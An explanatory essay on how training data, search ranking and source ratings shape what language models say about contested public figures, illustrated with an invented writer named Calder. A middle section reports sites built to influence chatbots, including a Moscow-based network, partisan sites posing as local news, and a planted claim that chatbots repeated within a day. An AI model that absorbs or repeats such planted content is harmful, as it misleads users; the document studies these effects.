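Most large collections start from Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages, and developers then filter out much of it. Some filters follow simple rules, such as removing duplicates. Others, as described in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025), score each page by how closely it resembles text the developer considers good, often Wikipedia. Newer filters use a language model to judge how educational a page is. One collection filtered this way, used in *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), keeps only pages that score at least 3 on a scale from 0 to 5.

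Such a filter could well keep a dry newspaper profile of Calder and drop an essay in which he mocks his critics. It would select pages by style rather than politics, but the effect on the model's description of him could be the same as if it selected by politics. None of these studies measured how filters treat contested figures.

Wikipedia passes filters of this kind easily, and developers often include it a second time as a separate source and may train on it repeatedly. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on Wikipedia about three times over but used less than half of its filtered web pages. Other websites also copy Wikipedia's articles. Even Grok, whose owner set up a rival encyclopedia, learned from a web that includes Wikipedia, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia*, a commentary on that rival.

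Crawlers, the programs that collect pages for archives and AI companies, normally can't get past paywalls. From one of Calder's paid essays, they may collect only the title and a few lines. Newspapers have paywalls too, but they often show the first paragraph for free, including the words that introduce him.

Podcasters have a different problem, because spoken words don't enter a model's training text unless someone transcribes them. A podcaster with a thousand hours of recordings can be represented mainly by articles that quote the worst minute. Transcripts made by fans or the developer would help, but automatic transcripts often leave out who is speaking, so when a host interviews an extremist, the model could attribute the guest's words to the host.

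Many news sites now also turn AI crawlers away, mostly through robots.txt, a public file that lists which crawlers may collect which pages. According to *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), 60.0% of reputable news sites that had such a file completely barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Across six snapshots from September 2023 to May 2025, the reputable sites kept adding restrictions while the misinformation sites changed little.

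If newspapers keep closing their sites to crawlers, newer training data could contain less of their reporting and relatively more from sites that nobody checks. That would weaken the usual complaint that models learn too much from the mainstream press. But the effect may be smaller than the percentages suggest. Blocking one company's crawler doesn't block the others, and a crawler can ignore robots.txt, although some sites also block crawlers by technical means. Older archives still hold pages from before the restrictions, and some publishers sell AI companies licences to their articles.

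The study's figures end in May 2025, so they don't show which outlets block crawlers now. For Calder, the tester can open the current robots.txt of his newsletter and of each newspaper that has written about him. The Internet Archive often has older copies of these files, which matter more for a model that has already finished training.

### The politics of the training text

Filters and paywalls affect everyone who writes online, but many contested figures also suspect that the training text leans against their politics. Ceron and colleagues tested this by taking random samples from six collections used to train three open models. They had two language models label each English document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In the latest version of the study, left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in all six collections. The four pretraining collections have between about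 1.7 and 2.6 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. The two post-training collections have about 4.5 and 6.3 times as many, but they are far smaller and contain proportionally less politics. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents had a political leaning.

The labels are imperfect. On a test set of news articles, the two models together found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance could be larger than the study reports. They also gave a political label to about one in seven neutral articles. Neutral documents make up nearly all of a web collection, so even a much lower error rate there would add many mislabeled documents to both sides. The instructions defined left and right by the positions of American Democrats and Republicans, which don't fit a Turkish or Indian journalist very well.

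The researchers tried to confirm the imbalance by checking which news outlets the documents came from. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of the matching documents in the three collections they could check. This is weaker support than it seems, because they classed 74 of the 94 popular American outlets on their list as left-leaning, so equal contributions from every outlet would already have produced 79%. They also counted only documents that their classifier had already labelled left or right.

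Ceron and colleagues then compared the text with the models' opinions on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. They scored each collection on each issue by subtracting the number of documents opposed from the number in favour and dividing by the total of the two. In one collection, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, a score of 0.59. The models received similar scores for their answers to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites.

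Across the eight issues, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The average covers seven pairings of a model with a collection. The weakest correlation was 0.66, for Pythia, a 2023 model that often gave unusable answers, and it was not statistically significant. Each correlation is based on only eight points, so even the stronger ones are uncertain. For Falcon2, the plausible range is 0.46 to 0.98.

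A high correlation would be expected if models absorb opinions from their training text, but it doesn't prove that they do. The four pretraining collections correlate with one another at 0.96, so a model would probably match a collection it had never seen almost as well as its own. Post-training text often includes answers written by other language models, so some of the influence may run from models to text. The researchers call the link associative. To establish the cause, someone would have to train the same model twice, changing only the political balance of the text, and compare the answers.

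The study also measured opinions about policy, not descriptions of people. Most of the political text in a collection can favour generous welfare while most of its coverage of a left-wing podcaster comes from newspapers that dislike him. Text can also be slanted in ways unrelated to party politics. Ceron and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature* paper by Waight and others on Chinese state media in an open training collection. A model's description of a Chinese dissident may depend far more on the amount of state media in the collection than on its ratio of left-wing to right-wing text.

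### Wikipedia's tone

Rozado (2024) looked at descriptions of people more directly in *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. He collected 1,628 political terms, mostly names of politicians, judges, journalists and organisations, and found paragraphs that mention them in a 2022 copy of English Wikipedia. He then used GPT-3.5, a long-outdated OpenAI model, to label each mention as positive, neutral or negative.

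Right-of-centre names had somewhat more negative scores in most groups, including American presidents, members of Congress, governors and journalists, and Western prime ministers. Rozado found no such difference for British MPs or American think tanks. Individual scores also varied a lot. Of all the Western leaders, the Australian prime minister Tony Abbott had the most negative score, while Scott Morrison, from the same conservative party, roughly tied for the most positive.

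Bayer (2024) reviewed the report in Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper. He praised Rozado for publishing his data and for using existing lists of names, which made it hard to pick convenient examples. But Rozado apparently didn't compare GPT-3.5's labels with those of human readers. That comparison matters because GPT-3.5 labelled one paragraph Bayer reproduces as negative towards a conservative think tank, although the paragraph says only that a trade union had clashed with the group.

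Bayer's other main objection is that Rozado assumes an unbiased encyclopedia would be equally positive about both sides. Under due weight, if reliable sources are harsher about one side, Wikipedia's articles should be too. He compares this with Wikipedia's list of Fields Medal winners, which is 97% male because the winners of that top mathematics prize are. Most of the names in Rozado's study are also American, so he may be judging an international encyclopedia by the political centre of one country. Wikipedia's choice of sources may still be biased, as Sanger argues, but Rozado's method can't separate such a bias from a real difference in how people behaved.

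The link from Wikipedia to language models is weaker still. Rozado compared word embeddings, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. He made one set from Wikipedia, obtained another from OpenAI, and measured how close each political name was to positive and negative words in each set. The agreement between the two sets was mild or moderate. In City Journal, the Manhattan Institute's magazine, he called this "preliminary evidence" and described the similarity as slight.

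The OpenAI embeddings came from a product for searching and comparing text, not from the models that write ChatGPT's answers. Rozado also accepts that something else could have influenced both Wikipedia and OpenAI's models. Newspapers are an obvious candidate, because Wikipedia's editors cite them and models can learn from them directly.

Rozado noted in 2024 that models seemed to have no strong political preferences until post-training. Ceron and colleagues have since found that the Olmo 3 model leans in the same direction before post-training as after it, but less strongly. Models answer questions erratically before post-training, so a weak or missing preference may partly reflect the difficulty of measuring it.

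### How a model can learn to trust an origin

So far, we have assumed that every sentence about Calder counts equally. But a sentence from a newspaper could influence the model more than one from a newsletter if the model has learned to treat the origin as a source-reputation signal. A source-reputation signal is anything about where a text comes from, rather than what it contains, that changes how much the model relies on it. Calling this "trust" is shorthand, since researchers can observe only that some statements change the model's later answers more than others do.

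Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) showed that this can happen in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. Their experiment went as follows:

1. They took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced the names with random strings, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz".
2. They wrote short definitions linking strings to names. Each began with one of two meaningless tags, which played the part of two sources.
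3. They trained a model on some of these definitions together with questions and answers. Definitions with the first tag always fitted the answers: if the tag introduced "xyz" as Cleopatra, the answers said that xyz was a queen. Definitions with the second tag never fitted.
4. They trained the model further on new definitions about other people, using both tags. This time there were no questions and answers, so nothing showed which definitions were right.
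5. They asked the model questions about the new people.

The model's answers followed the new definitions slightly more closely when those definitions had the first tag, and the difference was statistically reliable. Both tags were random strings, so the model could only have learned the difference between them from how each tag was used in the first round of training.

The researchers also tested tags that were not perfectly reliable. When the good tag was right 95% of the time, the model absorbed the false definitions under that tag more than the true definitions under the bad tag. If commercial models learn the same way, an error about Calder in a usually accurate newspaper could outweigh a correct statement in a newsletter with a poor record.

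The effect on a source with no record is less clear. When the researchers introduced a third tag that the model had never seen and asked directly for the person's name, the model did better with the new tag than with the reliable one. They couldn't explain this, and the reliable tag did better when they combined the two rounds of training. An unknown newsletter might therefore face no penalty.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies and measured how much information each model stored for its size. One eighth of the text was useful, meaning that the model saw each fact in it 100 times. The rest was junk, made up of biographies of so many other people that the model hardly ever saw the same one twice. Adding the junk cut the models' capacity for the useful facts to as little as a twentieth. When the researchers put a special marker at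 the start of every useful biography, the junk cut that capacity only by half.

The marker worked like a web address at the top of a page, and nobody told the model that it meant quality. But the junk consisted of facts too rare to learn rather than false claims. The experiment therefore shows that a marker can help a model find information that is repeated but not necessarily true, such as a rumour that appears on many sites.

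Gao and colleagues trained models on real web pages, putting the name of the website above each document for the first 90% of training. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters then did as well on ten standard tests as one trained without the names, using 33% less text. Adding a web address to a question after training also affected the model's answers. On one test of common sense, it scored 60.9% when the questions came under the address of a trivia site and 53.6% under that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

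When the researchers replaced every site name with its own scrambled string, the average score was exactly the same. The benefit therefore came from marking which documents shared a source, not from the meaning of a name like "wikipedia.org". Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may identify which groups are useful and learn more from them, much as in the random-tag experiment, or that it may organise what it learns better without distinguishing sources by quality. The test scores can't show which explanation is right.

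In a later paper, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi got a similar saving by putting full web addresses above the text, but they failed to reproduce the benefit from Gao and colleagues' own recipe. The improvement appeared when the test question came with five worked examples but almost vanished when the question stood alone, as "Who is Calder?" does.

In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and Hashemi's team found that detailed quality scores could also speed up training, and that the site name alone helped less than the full address. The internal activity of models trained with addresses also carried more information about a document's quality and author. This fits the idea that such models learn something about sources, although the researchers say they still don't clearly understand why addresses help.

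None of these experiments used a commercial model or asked about a living person. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and two of the studies relied on artificial text. Developers usually remove web addresses before training, and outsiders rarely know whether a given company keeps them. Without addresses, a model would have to learn from clues such as bylines, house style or phrases like "according to Reuters", which these experiments didn't test. Post-training could also strengthen or cancel what the model had learned. The experiments also cover only what a model learns in training, which may differ from how it treats a named source in a document it is given.

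### Calder's share of the descriptions

A rough count with invented figures shows how this could affect Calder. Suppose one in 20 of his 300 free essays describes him, which makes 15 descriptions. Each of the 40 newspaper articles also describes him once, and the model is trained on each article three times, because other sites reprint it or the developer reuses the text, which makes 120 more. The model is also trained on his encyclopedia entry 20 times, counting copies. Calder wrote about 10% of the resulting 155 descriptions, counting repeats. Without the paywall, his 1,200 essays would contain 60 descriptions, and his share would be 30%.

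The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Assumption changed | Calder's essays | Newspapers | Encyclopedia | Calder's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 120 | 20 | 10% |
| No paywall | 60 | 120 | 20 | 30% |
| One free essay in ten describes him | 30 | 120 | 20 | 18% |
| The model sees each article only once | 15 | 40 | 20 | 20% |
| Every newspaper keeps the crawler out | 15 | 0 | 20 | 43% |

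Even in the last row, newspapers would have a strong influence, because the encyclopedia's editors would have relied on the same 40 articles. In the original count, the 31 articles about the dispute account for 93 of the 155 exposures, or 60%. If the encyclopedia entry also mentions the dispute, the share rises to 73%.

A model could also learn to give more weight to newspapers and the encyclopedia than to newsletters, which would reduce Calder's share further. If each exposure from those sources counted twice as much as one from a newsletter, his share would fall from 10% to 5%. The factor of two is invented as well, and none of the experiments measured such a weight for a commercial model.

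These shares don't predict how often the fifty answers will mention the dispute. A model may repeat the most common description nearly every time, so a 60% share of the text could become 95% of the answers. It may also have stored too little about Calder to describe him at all. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to reach their full storage capacity, and stored roughly half as much after 100. The 155 exposures for Calder are spread over different facts, although a large commercial model has far more capacity than the ones they tested.

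The variety of texts about a person matters as well as the number. In earlier work, Allen-Zhu and Li found that when each biography always appeared in the same words, models could recite it but almost never use it to answer questions. A model may therefore learn less from twenty copies of one encyclopedia entry than from twenty different articles.

The same finding limits what Calder could do for himself. If he put the same one-sentence biography at the foot of all 300 free essays, he would write 68% of the descriptions, even with the paywall in place. But a filter that removes repeated text might delete most of the copies. If he varied the wording to avoid this, he might well change how models introduce him, whether or not the new description was accurate.

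## Gathering sources when the model can search

A chatbot that can search doesn't have to rely on the description it learned in training, but the search may lead it back to the same newspaper articles. The model's search terms, the pages the search engine has collected and the order of the results all depend partly on reputation. Calder, the invented writer, has a strong reputation among his 600,000 subscribers, but search engines can observe very little of it.

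### From the question to the citation

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which the model works out what the user is asking, splits the question into several searches, collects and ranks pages, and writes a summary with links. Calder's essays could be lost at any of these stages, but companies publish too few details of their systems for outsiders to say exactly where a given chatbot would lose them.

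The model first rewrites the question. Many people are named Calder, so "Who is Calder?" is a poor search, and the model adds words based on what it learned in training. If it learned mostly about the dispute, it may search for "Calder newsletter controversy" and get pages about a controversy, even from a search engine that treats every site alike. A search for "Calder essays" would return different pages.

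The search engine can return only pages that its crawler has collected. Calder's paywall hides 900 of his 1,200 essays from search, just as it does from training, and some sites refuse crawlers or admit only those of companies that pay. A site can also block crawlers by accident. Ballotpedia's chief executive told Duncan and Schaul (2026), for *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine*, that faulty security settings had blocked ChatGPT from the site until October 2026. Ballotpedia is a long-established American election reference with a staff of about 90. Outside researchers discovered its block, but a newsletter writer with the same fault might never hear of it.

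Ranking relies most openly on signals of a source's reputation. Ordinary search engines look at how well a page matches the search, how many other sites link to it, and signs of expertise and authority. Newspapers attract links from all over the web, while a subscriber who loves one of Calder's essays will probably forward the email, which creates no link. AI search engines seem to inherit some of this ranking. Zhang and colleagues found that when these engines cited a site that also appeared in ordinary results, it was most often the one Google or Bing had put first. A search for a writer's full name often brings up the writer's own site, which helps Calder, but the site's front page may hold little more than headlines and a subscription form.

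Next, the model chooses which results to open, usually from a title, a site name and a line or two of text. It may favour names that were common in its training text, or sites that the developer's standing instructions recommend. Clear pages may also do better. The pages that AI engines cited were somewhat easier to read than those from Google and Bing, and sites that only AI engines cited tended to contain more links to other sites. An essay that takes 3,000 words to reach its point is at a disadvantage against an article that explains who Calder is in its second sentence. If Calder's own page is one of ten results, even a model that opens four at random will miss it 60% of the time.

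Finally, the model selects which pages to cite. Zhang and colleagues counted an average of 4.3 linked pages per AI answer, compared with 10.3 on the first page of an ordinary search. Grok gave no links in 82% of its answers, and Gemini gave none in 38%. The model may have read pages it didn't cite, so a missing link to Calder's newsletter doesn't prove that the model never opened it. The model may also link to his front page without having read any of his essays.

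### What the citation audits counted

Most audits cover only this last stage, because outsiders can see only the citations. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 24,069 conversations that people had with 12 search models between March and May 2025. The answers contained 366,087 citations, 9% of them to news outlets. The table breaks down the news citations.

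| Provider | Left-leaning outlets | Centre | Right-leaning outlets | Share going to the 20 most-cited outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% | 67.3% |
| Google | 26.3% | 72.8% | 0.8% | 31.9% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 75.2% | 1.2% | 28.5% |

(Yang's text gives the centre shares of Google and Perplexity the other way round, but the rows add up to about 100% only in this order.)

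Yang calls this a pronounced liberal bias. The study classed outlets by whether Democrats or Republicans shared their links on Twitter, which makes the centre broad enough to include the *New York Times*, CNN and the *Guardian*. Anyone who considers those outlets left-wing will think the imbalance is larger than the table suggests. But the study didn't measure how many right-leaning outlets had published a good page on each question, so it can't show that the models passed them over. Most of the questions weren't about politics.

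Two news agencies, Reuters and the Associated Press, received 35% of the news citations in OpenAI's answers. Agencies mostly report events and seldom discuss anyone's essays, so a model that relies on them will probably find coverage of a contested figure only when something has gone wrong.

Zhang and colleagues appear to have found the opposite. They ran 55,936 queries on six AI search engines and on Google and Bing. Many of the queries were built from search terms trending in the United States in summer 2025. Both studies used the Gini index, which is 0 when every site gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a few sites get nearly all of them. All six AI engines scored lower than Google and Bing, so they spread their citations more evenly. The difference was statistically reliable only for Gemini and Grok, and for ChatGPT compared with Google alone.

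The two results are compatible. Yang looked only at news outlets and didn't compare AI engines with an ordinary search engine, while Zhang's team counted every kind of site. An AI engine can spread most of its citations over thousands of obscure sites and still cite Reuters nearly every time it cites news. Zhang's team also found that ChatGPT cited Reuters and the Associated Press more often than Google and Bing did.

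Calder's chances therefore depend on what kind of search the model runs. If it searches the whole web, his newsletter may do better than it would on Google. In Zhang's study, 37% of all sites appeared only in AI answers, and every AI engine except ChatGPT tended to cite less popular sites than Google and Bing did. If the model searches for news, he has to compete with the agencies. Yang calculated the Gini index only over outlets with at least one citation, so it can't show how often a newsletter like his is never cited at all.

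Relying on Wikipedia can also bring back the established-media standard. In Zhang's study, Wikipedia made up nearly a third of the appearances by sites with a credibility rating, and 41% for Gemini. A model that relies on a person's Wikipedia article takes on Wikipedia's limits on self-published work, even if its developer never chose them.

More recent audits tested whether the answers were right. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test in which Stanford researchers put 2,100 multiple-choice questions to six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026, using each day's stories from six regional BBC services. The best models answered about 95% correctly. Of the 1,497 wrong answers, 39% came from failing to find a relevant page and 33% from finding a page on the same subject with different facts. When a model did find the right page, it nearly always gave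 the right answer.

Average accuracy was 79% for Hindi and between 89% and 91% for the other five services. The chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet, even for questions in Hindi. A person who asks in Hindi about Ravish Kumar, the Indian journalist who left NDTV, could therefore get an answer based on what English-language writers found interesting about him. All the test questions came from servers in the United States, which may have made this worse.

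The Stanford HAI audit also shows that a citation count may reveal little about a model's judgement. Grok 4 linked to the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while GPT-5 did so in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. The BBC bars AI crawlers and has threatened to sue companies that ignore the ban, so the researchers attribute the gap largely to which companies comply. If Calder's newsletter never appears in a chatbot's citations, it is worth checking whether its site blocks AI crawlers before alleging bias.

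Forum AI got a harsher result when it asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36% contained a factual error. The 90% figure combines all three faults, so it doesn't show how often the choice of sources was the problem.

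These audits show which sites AI search tends to use and where it goes wrong. None of them included "who is this person?" questions about contested figures, and nobody has measured how often AI search opens those figures' own work.

### Approved sources or the open web

A developer who distrusts open search can limit the model to approved documents. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in Iceland before a referendum on resuming membership talks with the European Union. A Gemini-based system answered 287 questions twice, once from an archive of expert articles and once by searching the web. Five social-science students with a background in European affairs then reviewed 449 of the answers.

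The students flagged at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 35% of the web answers they reviewed. They could flag archive articles only for being out of date, so this rate can't be compared with the archive's. But the web answers addressed the question 91.5% of the time and the archive answers only 48.5%, because nobody had updated the archive since 2013. When the archive didn't cover a question, the answer usually made that clear. Answers with flagged sources read about as well as the others, so a bad source was hard to notice from the writing.

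Two of the students' most common objections were that a source was partisan and that it was an opinion piece. Those objections are sensible for a source on EU fisheries rules, but Calder's opinion pieces are the primary source for what he argues. Under the system's instructions, the model had to avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites. A chatbot that followed the same instructions when describing Calder would exclude nearly everything he has written.

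The model didn't follow the instructions very closely, however. Einarsson and colleagues ran the questions again with and without the list of trusted sites. The list raised those sites' share of citations only from 12% to 21%. Small technical changes may have mattered more. The original system never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, and the Icelandic outlets it cited had audiences politically to the right of the general population. The later runs used the same model and questions but a different format for listing citations. In those runs, RÚV received 50 citations with the list and 50 without it, and the rightward lean disappeared. A sentence in the instructions may have little effect, so a developer who wants the model to open a writer's own work should build that step into the search system and check that it happened.

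Good documents can help a model a great deal when somebody has already done the research. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. Giving the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles more than tripled their average score. But the summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts, so the test mostly shows that a model can find and repeat a verdict, and few of Calder's claims are likely to have one.

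### Ratings for outlets

A developer can buy ratings of whole sites instead of approving documents one by one. NewsGuard, an American company, employs journalists who score news sites from 0 to 100. Its nine criteria include whether a site repeatedly publishes false claims, corrects its errors, separates news from opinion and discloses its owner. None of them requires a newsroom, so a careful writer's newsletter could score well if NewsGuard reviewed it.

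NewsGuard announced in May 2026 that its ratings would appear in ChatGPT and Gemini. They appear through NewsGuard's own browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). The extension labels sources for subscribers but doesn't change the answer. A developer could also use such scores to decide which pages the model reads. That would affect every user, and a low-scoring site could disappear without anyone noticing.

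The best argument for ratings is that a model has to judge unfamiliar sites somehow, and published criteria are easier to challenge than whatever the model picked up in training. Different raters also seem to agree fairly well, though the evidence here is weaker than it looks. DeVerna and colleagues found that OpenAI's search models tended to cite highly rated, left-leaning sources, and the pattern remained when they replaced NewsGuard's scores with another list, but that list was compiled partly from NewsGuard's ratings.

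A score for a whole site can also be wrong for a particular page. In the Icelandic study, reviewers flagged several pages from Vísir, a mainstream news site, as untrustworthy, all of them opinion pieces contributed by members of the public. Conversely, a reliable newsletter can be rated too low. Many newsletters share a hosting company's web address with thousands of others, so one score for that address would give a careful historian and a seller of fake cures the same rating.

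Many newsletters have no credibility score, so the developer has to decide how to treat them. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, excluded unrated sites when they measured the credibility of the sources that four assistants cited for 100 claims. That is reasonable in an audit, but it gives an assistant no credit for opening an unrated writer's own essay. A live search system that treated "unrated" as "unreliable" would penalise Calder because nobody had reviewed him.

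Conservatives have long accused NewsGuard of marking down right-wing outlets, which the company denies, and US officials have taken up the complaint. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, who soon became chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote to Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft to ask about their dealings with NewsGuard, and accused them of belonging to a "censorship cartel". In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from NewsGuard during an inquiry into advertising boycotts. As with Wikipedia's list of outlets, only a comparison of error rates, not official pressure, could show that a score is wrong.

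Einarsson and colleagues object more broadly that an approved list gives editorial power to whoever maintains it. They suggest showing readers where information comes from, or letting them choose which kinds of site a search may use. Letting readers choose would suit those who distrust newspapers, but somebody still has to set the default for everyone else.

NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem, because evidence that chatbots cite bad sources helps it sell ratings. In March 2025 it reported that a Moscow-based network of sites called Pravda was spreading false claims to influence chatbots, as Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes. NewsGuard said that chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of answers. A peer-reviewed reply, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four chatbots and found that 5% of their 416 answers repeated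 the claims and 8% referred to the network's sites. It criticises NewsGuard for withholding its full set of questions and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to debunk it. The two tests used different questions, so the difference between their results doesn't measure NewsGuard's error.

### Sites built to influence chatbots

According to the reply, nearly all the references to Pravda sites came in answers to narrow questions that reliable outlets hadn't covered. Such gaps, which researchers call data voids, form easily around people whom newspapers ignore. If nobody has written a careful profile of Calder, a model may find a profile published by a fan or an enemy instead. Einarsson and colleagues mention a journalist who put an invented claim on a personal web page and saw chatbots repeat it within a day.

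If a developer responded to complaints about ratings by dropping reputation signals altogether, it would be easier for partisan sites to be cited as local news. In the American midterm campaign of 2026, political groups from both parties ran sites that looked like local newspapers. The Alaska Independent belonged to American Independent Media, a left-leaning publisher, and The Alaska Navigator to One Nation, a group aligned with the Republicans. NewsGuard's analysts tested seven chatbots with questions connected to 12 such sites, six on each side. According to Novaknown, 48% of the 168 answers cited at least one of the sites, ranging from 29% for Grok to 71% for ChatGPT, and only one answer identified a site as partisan. NewsGuard chose subjects that these sites covered, so the rate for ordinary questions may be much lower.

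Left-leaning sites appeared in 36% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 12%. NewsGuard pointed out that the progressive networks had published far more often. That may explain the difference even if the chatbots have no political preference, and it suggests that sites can get cited more by publishing more.

NPR, the American public radio network, found a similar problem without NewsGuard's involvement. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported that ChatGPT was citing sites of unknown origin. One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same Democratic candidate. ChatGPT cited the group of sites in 19 answers, about half of those in the test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). Google's products did not promote the sites, so a search company can evidently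 filter them out. NPR's test doesn't show whether the same filters also demote honest newsletters.

Some sites cause trouble even though they are open about what they are. The Ballot Brief is an election guide that Ben Torres Ezrick built with teams of AI agents, partly for chatbots to read. *Washington Post* reporters Duncan and Schaul asked six companies' chatbots for a voter guide for an address in every American county. ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers and Copilot in 75%. The site had merged two California candidates named Robert Garcia into one profile. It also listed a senator as a supporter of a bill that passed before he joined the Senate, and Copilot made the same mistake in one of its answers. After the reporters contacted OpenAI, ChatGPT's rate fell to 4%, while Claude, which had used established guides, began citing the site frequently.

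Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, worries about a political slant as well. The evidence that Ezrick is "right-wing" is that he was head of marketing at Rumble, a video site popular with the American right. He has also held senior jobs at Google and Zoom, and the *Post* reported factual mistakes without alleging bias. A model that repeated the headline would be describing Ezrick's politics on the basis of one job.

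Like these sites, Calder's newsletter has no editor, publishes a lot, and gets few links from newspapers, so a filter based on fame would treat them much the same. Checking who is behind a site works better. Calder publishes under his own name and has 1,200 dated essays that people can hold against him, while NPR couldn't find out who ran the Kalamazoo Beacon. If a site discloses its owner, the model can also check whether the owner has a stake in the subject. These checks establish where a page came from, but its claims still need evidence.

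### A search procedure for Calder

A single search for Calder's name would probably bring back several versions of the same newspaper story. The model should instead run a separate search for each kind of source it needs, using neutral words and leaving out "controversy" unless it is looking for the dispute. It first has to make sure that the pages concern the right Calder, by matching details such as the newsletter's name, or it may repeat the mistake with the two Robert Garcias. The search then has six parts:

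1. *His most-read work.* The model looks for the essays that the newsletter lists as most popular and for those that other writers link to most. It adds a few at random from the 300 free ones, because the popular essays may be unusual.
2. *The disputed passage in full.* The 31 articles on the dispute should make it possible to identify the essay. The model opens the essay itself and reads well before and after the lines that newspapers quoted. It also looks for an archived copy, in case Calder changed the text after the complaints.
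3. *Original records.* If the dispute concerns a medical study, the model opens the study. If there was a lawsuit, it looks for the ruling.
4. *His strongest critics.* These are the ones who quote him accurately and give evidence, and they may not be the most famous. The model traces repeated stories back to the first report.
5. *Informed admirers.* A specialist who explains what Calder got right is more useful than a hundred enthusiastic comments. Such people may write in journals, on their own sites or in other newsletters, so the model can't look only in newspapers.
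6. *His replies.* The model searches his site for responses and corrections, including any that he published months later. A newspaper's "Calder did not respond" may have been true only on the day it went to press.

At this stage, the model only has to make sure that each of these sources has a chance to be read. How it should decide between them when they conflict is a separate problem.

The model can stop searching once it has at least one good source of each kind and two more searches, worded differently, turn up nothing new. If it can't find an informed admirer after two or three real attempts, it should leave that part empty, because a weak source chosen for balance would mislead the reader. Before repeating an accusation, the model should also open the disputed passage, or establish that it can't, and look for a reply.

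All this could easily require 15 or 20 web pages, several times as many as most AI answers cite. For people whom users often ask about, the developer could run the search in advance, save a dated list of sources, and repeat the search every few months or when something new happens. More careful models may also choose better sources without special instructions. Vykopal and colleagues found that 86% of the rated sources GPT-5 cited were credible when it used its slower "thinking" mode, compared with 70% when it didn't. They didn't test whether the slower mode was better at finding a person's own writing.

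Sometimes the model won't be able to open the main work. The disputed essay may be one of the 900 behind the paywall, and the model shouldn't try to get around it. It can look for a free extract, a public talk on the same subject or a long quotation in an article. If those fail, it should tell the reader what it read and which part of the answer is affected. With invented details, the disclosure might be:

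> This description draws on 12 of Calder's free essays and on newspaper articles. The essay at the centre of the dispute is for subscribers only, so the account of it here comes from newspapers that quoted it.

The model should tell readers when the most serious claim in its answer rests on other people's quotations. "Some sources were unavailable" would be true, but readers couldn't learn this from it. The body of the answer has to match the disclosure. If the model has seen the disputed lines only in a newspaper, it should write "according to the newspaper, Calder wrote", and if it has read only his free essays, it shouldn't say what his essays are usually like.

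## Weighing sources that disagree

Suppose a search for Calder, the invented writer, returns a newspaper report that he misquoted a medical study and his reply that he quoted it correctly. A search system typically combines both documents with the user's question in one text, and the model generates its answer from all of it. This design doesn't force the model to compare the documents before it writes. It may report the disagreement, but it may also follow one document and drop the other without telling the reader. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) summarises earlier research in which models generally failed to point out such conflicts.

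Readers can't notice a conflict between sources if the answer leaves it out, so it matters why a model favors one document over another. Experiments have found that the choice depends partly on whose name is on a document and how often the same text appears, which have little to do with the document's content.

### Government first, individuals last

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) measured source preference, a model's tendency to favour a claim because of its stated source, with the content held constant. They needed conflicts that no model could settle from memory, so they changed one detail at a time about 373 fictional people, buildings, companies and other entities. For example, Sarah Kim was born in October 1986 in one version and in August 1987 in the other. This produced 7,440 conflicting pairs, which they attributed to fictional government agencies, newspapers,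 private individuals and social media users. Thirteen open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, had to pick one of the two versions.

The researchers compared how likely a model was to choose answer A with and without sources:

> source preference = P(A) with sources − P(A) without sources

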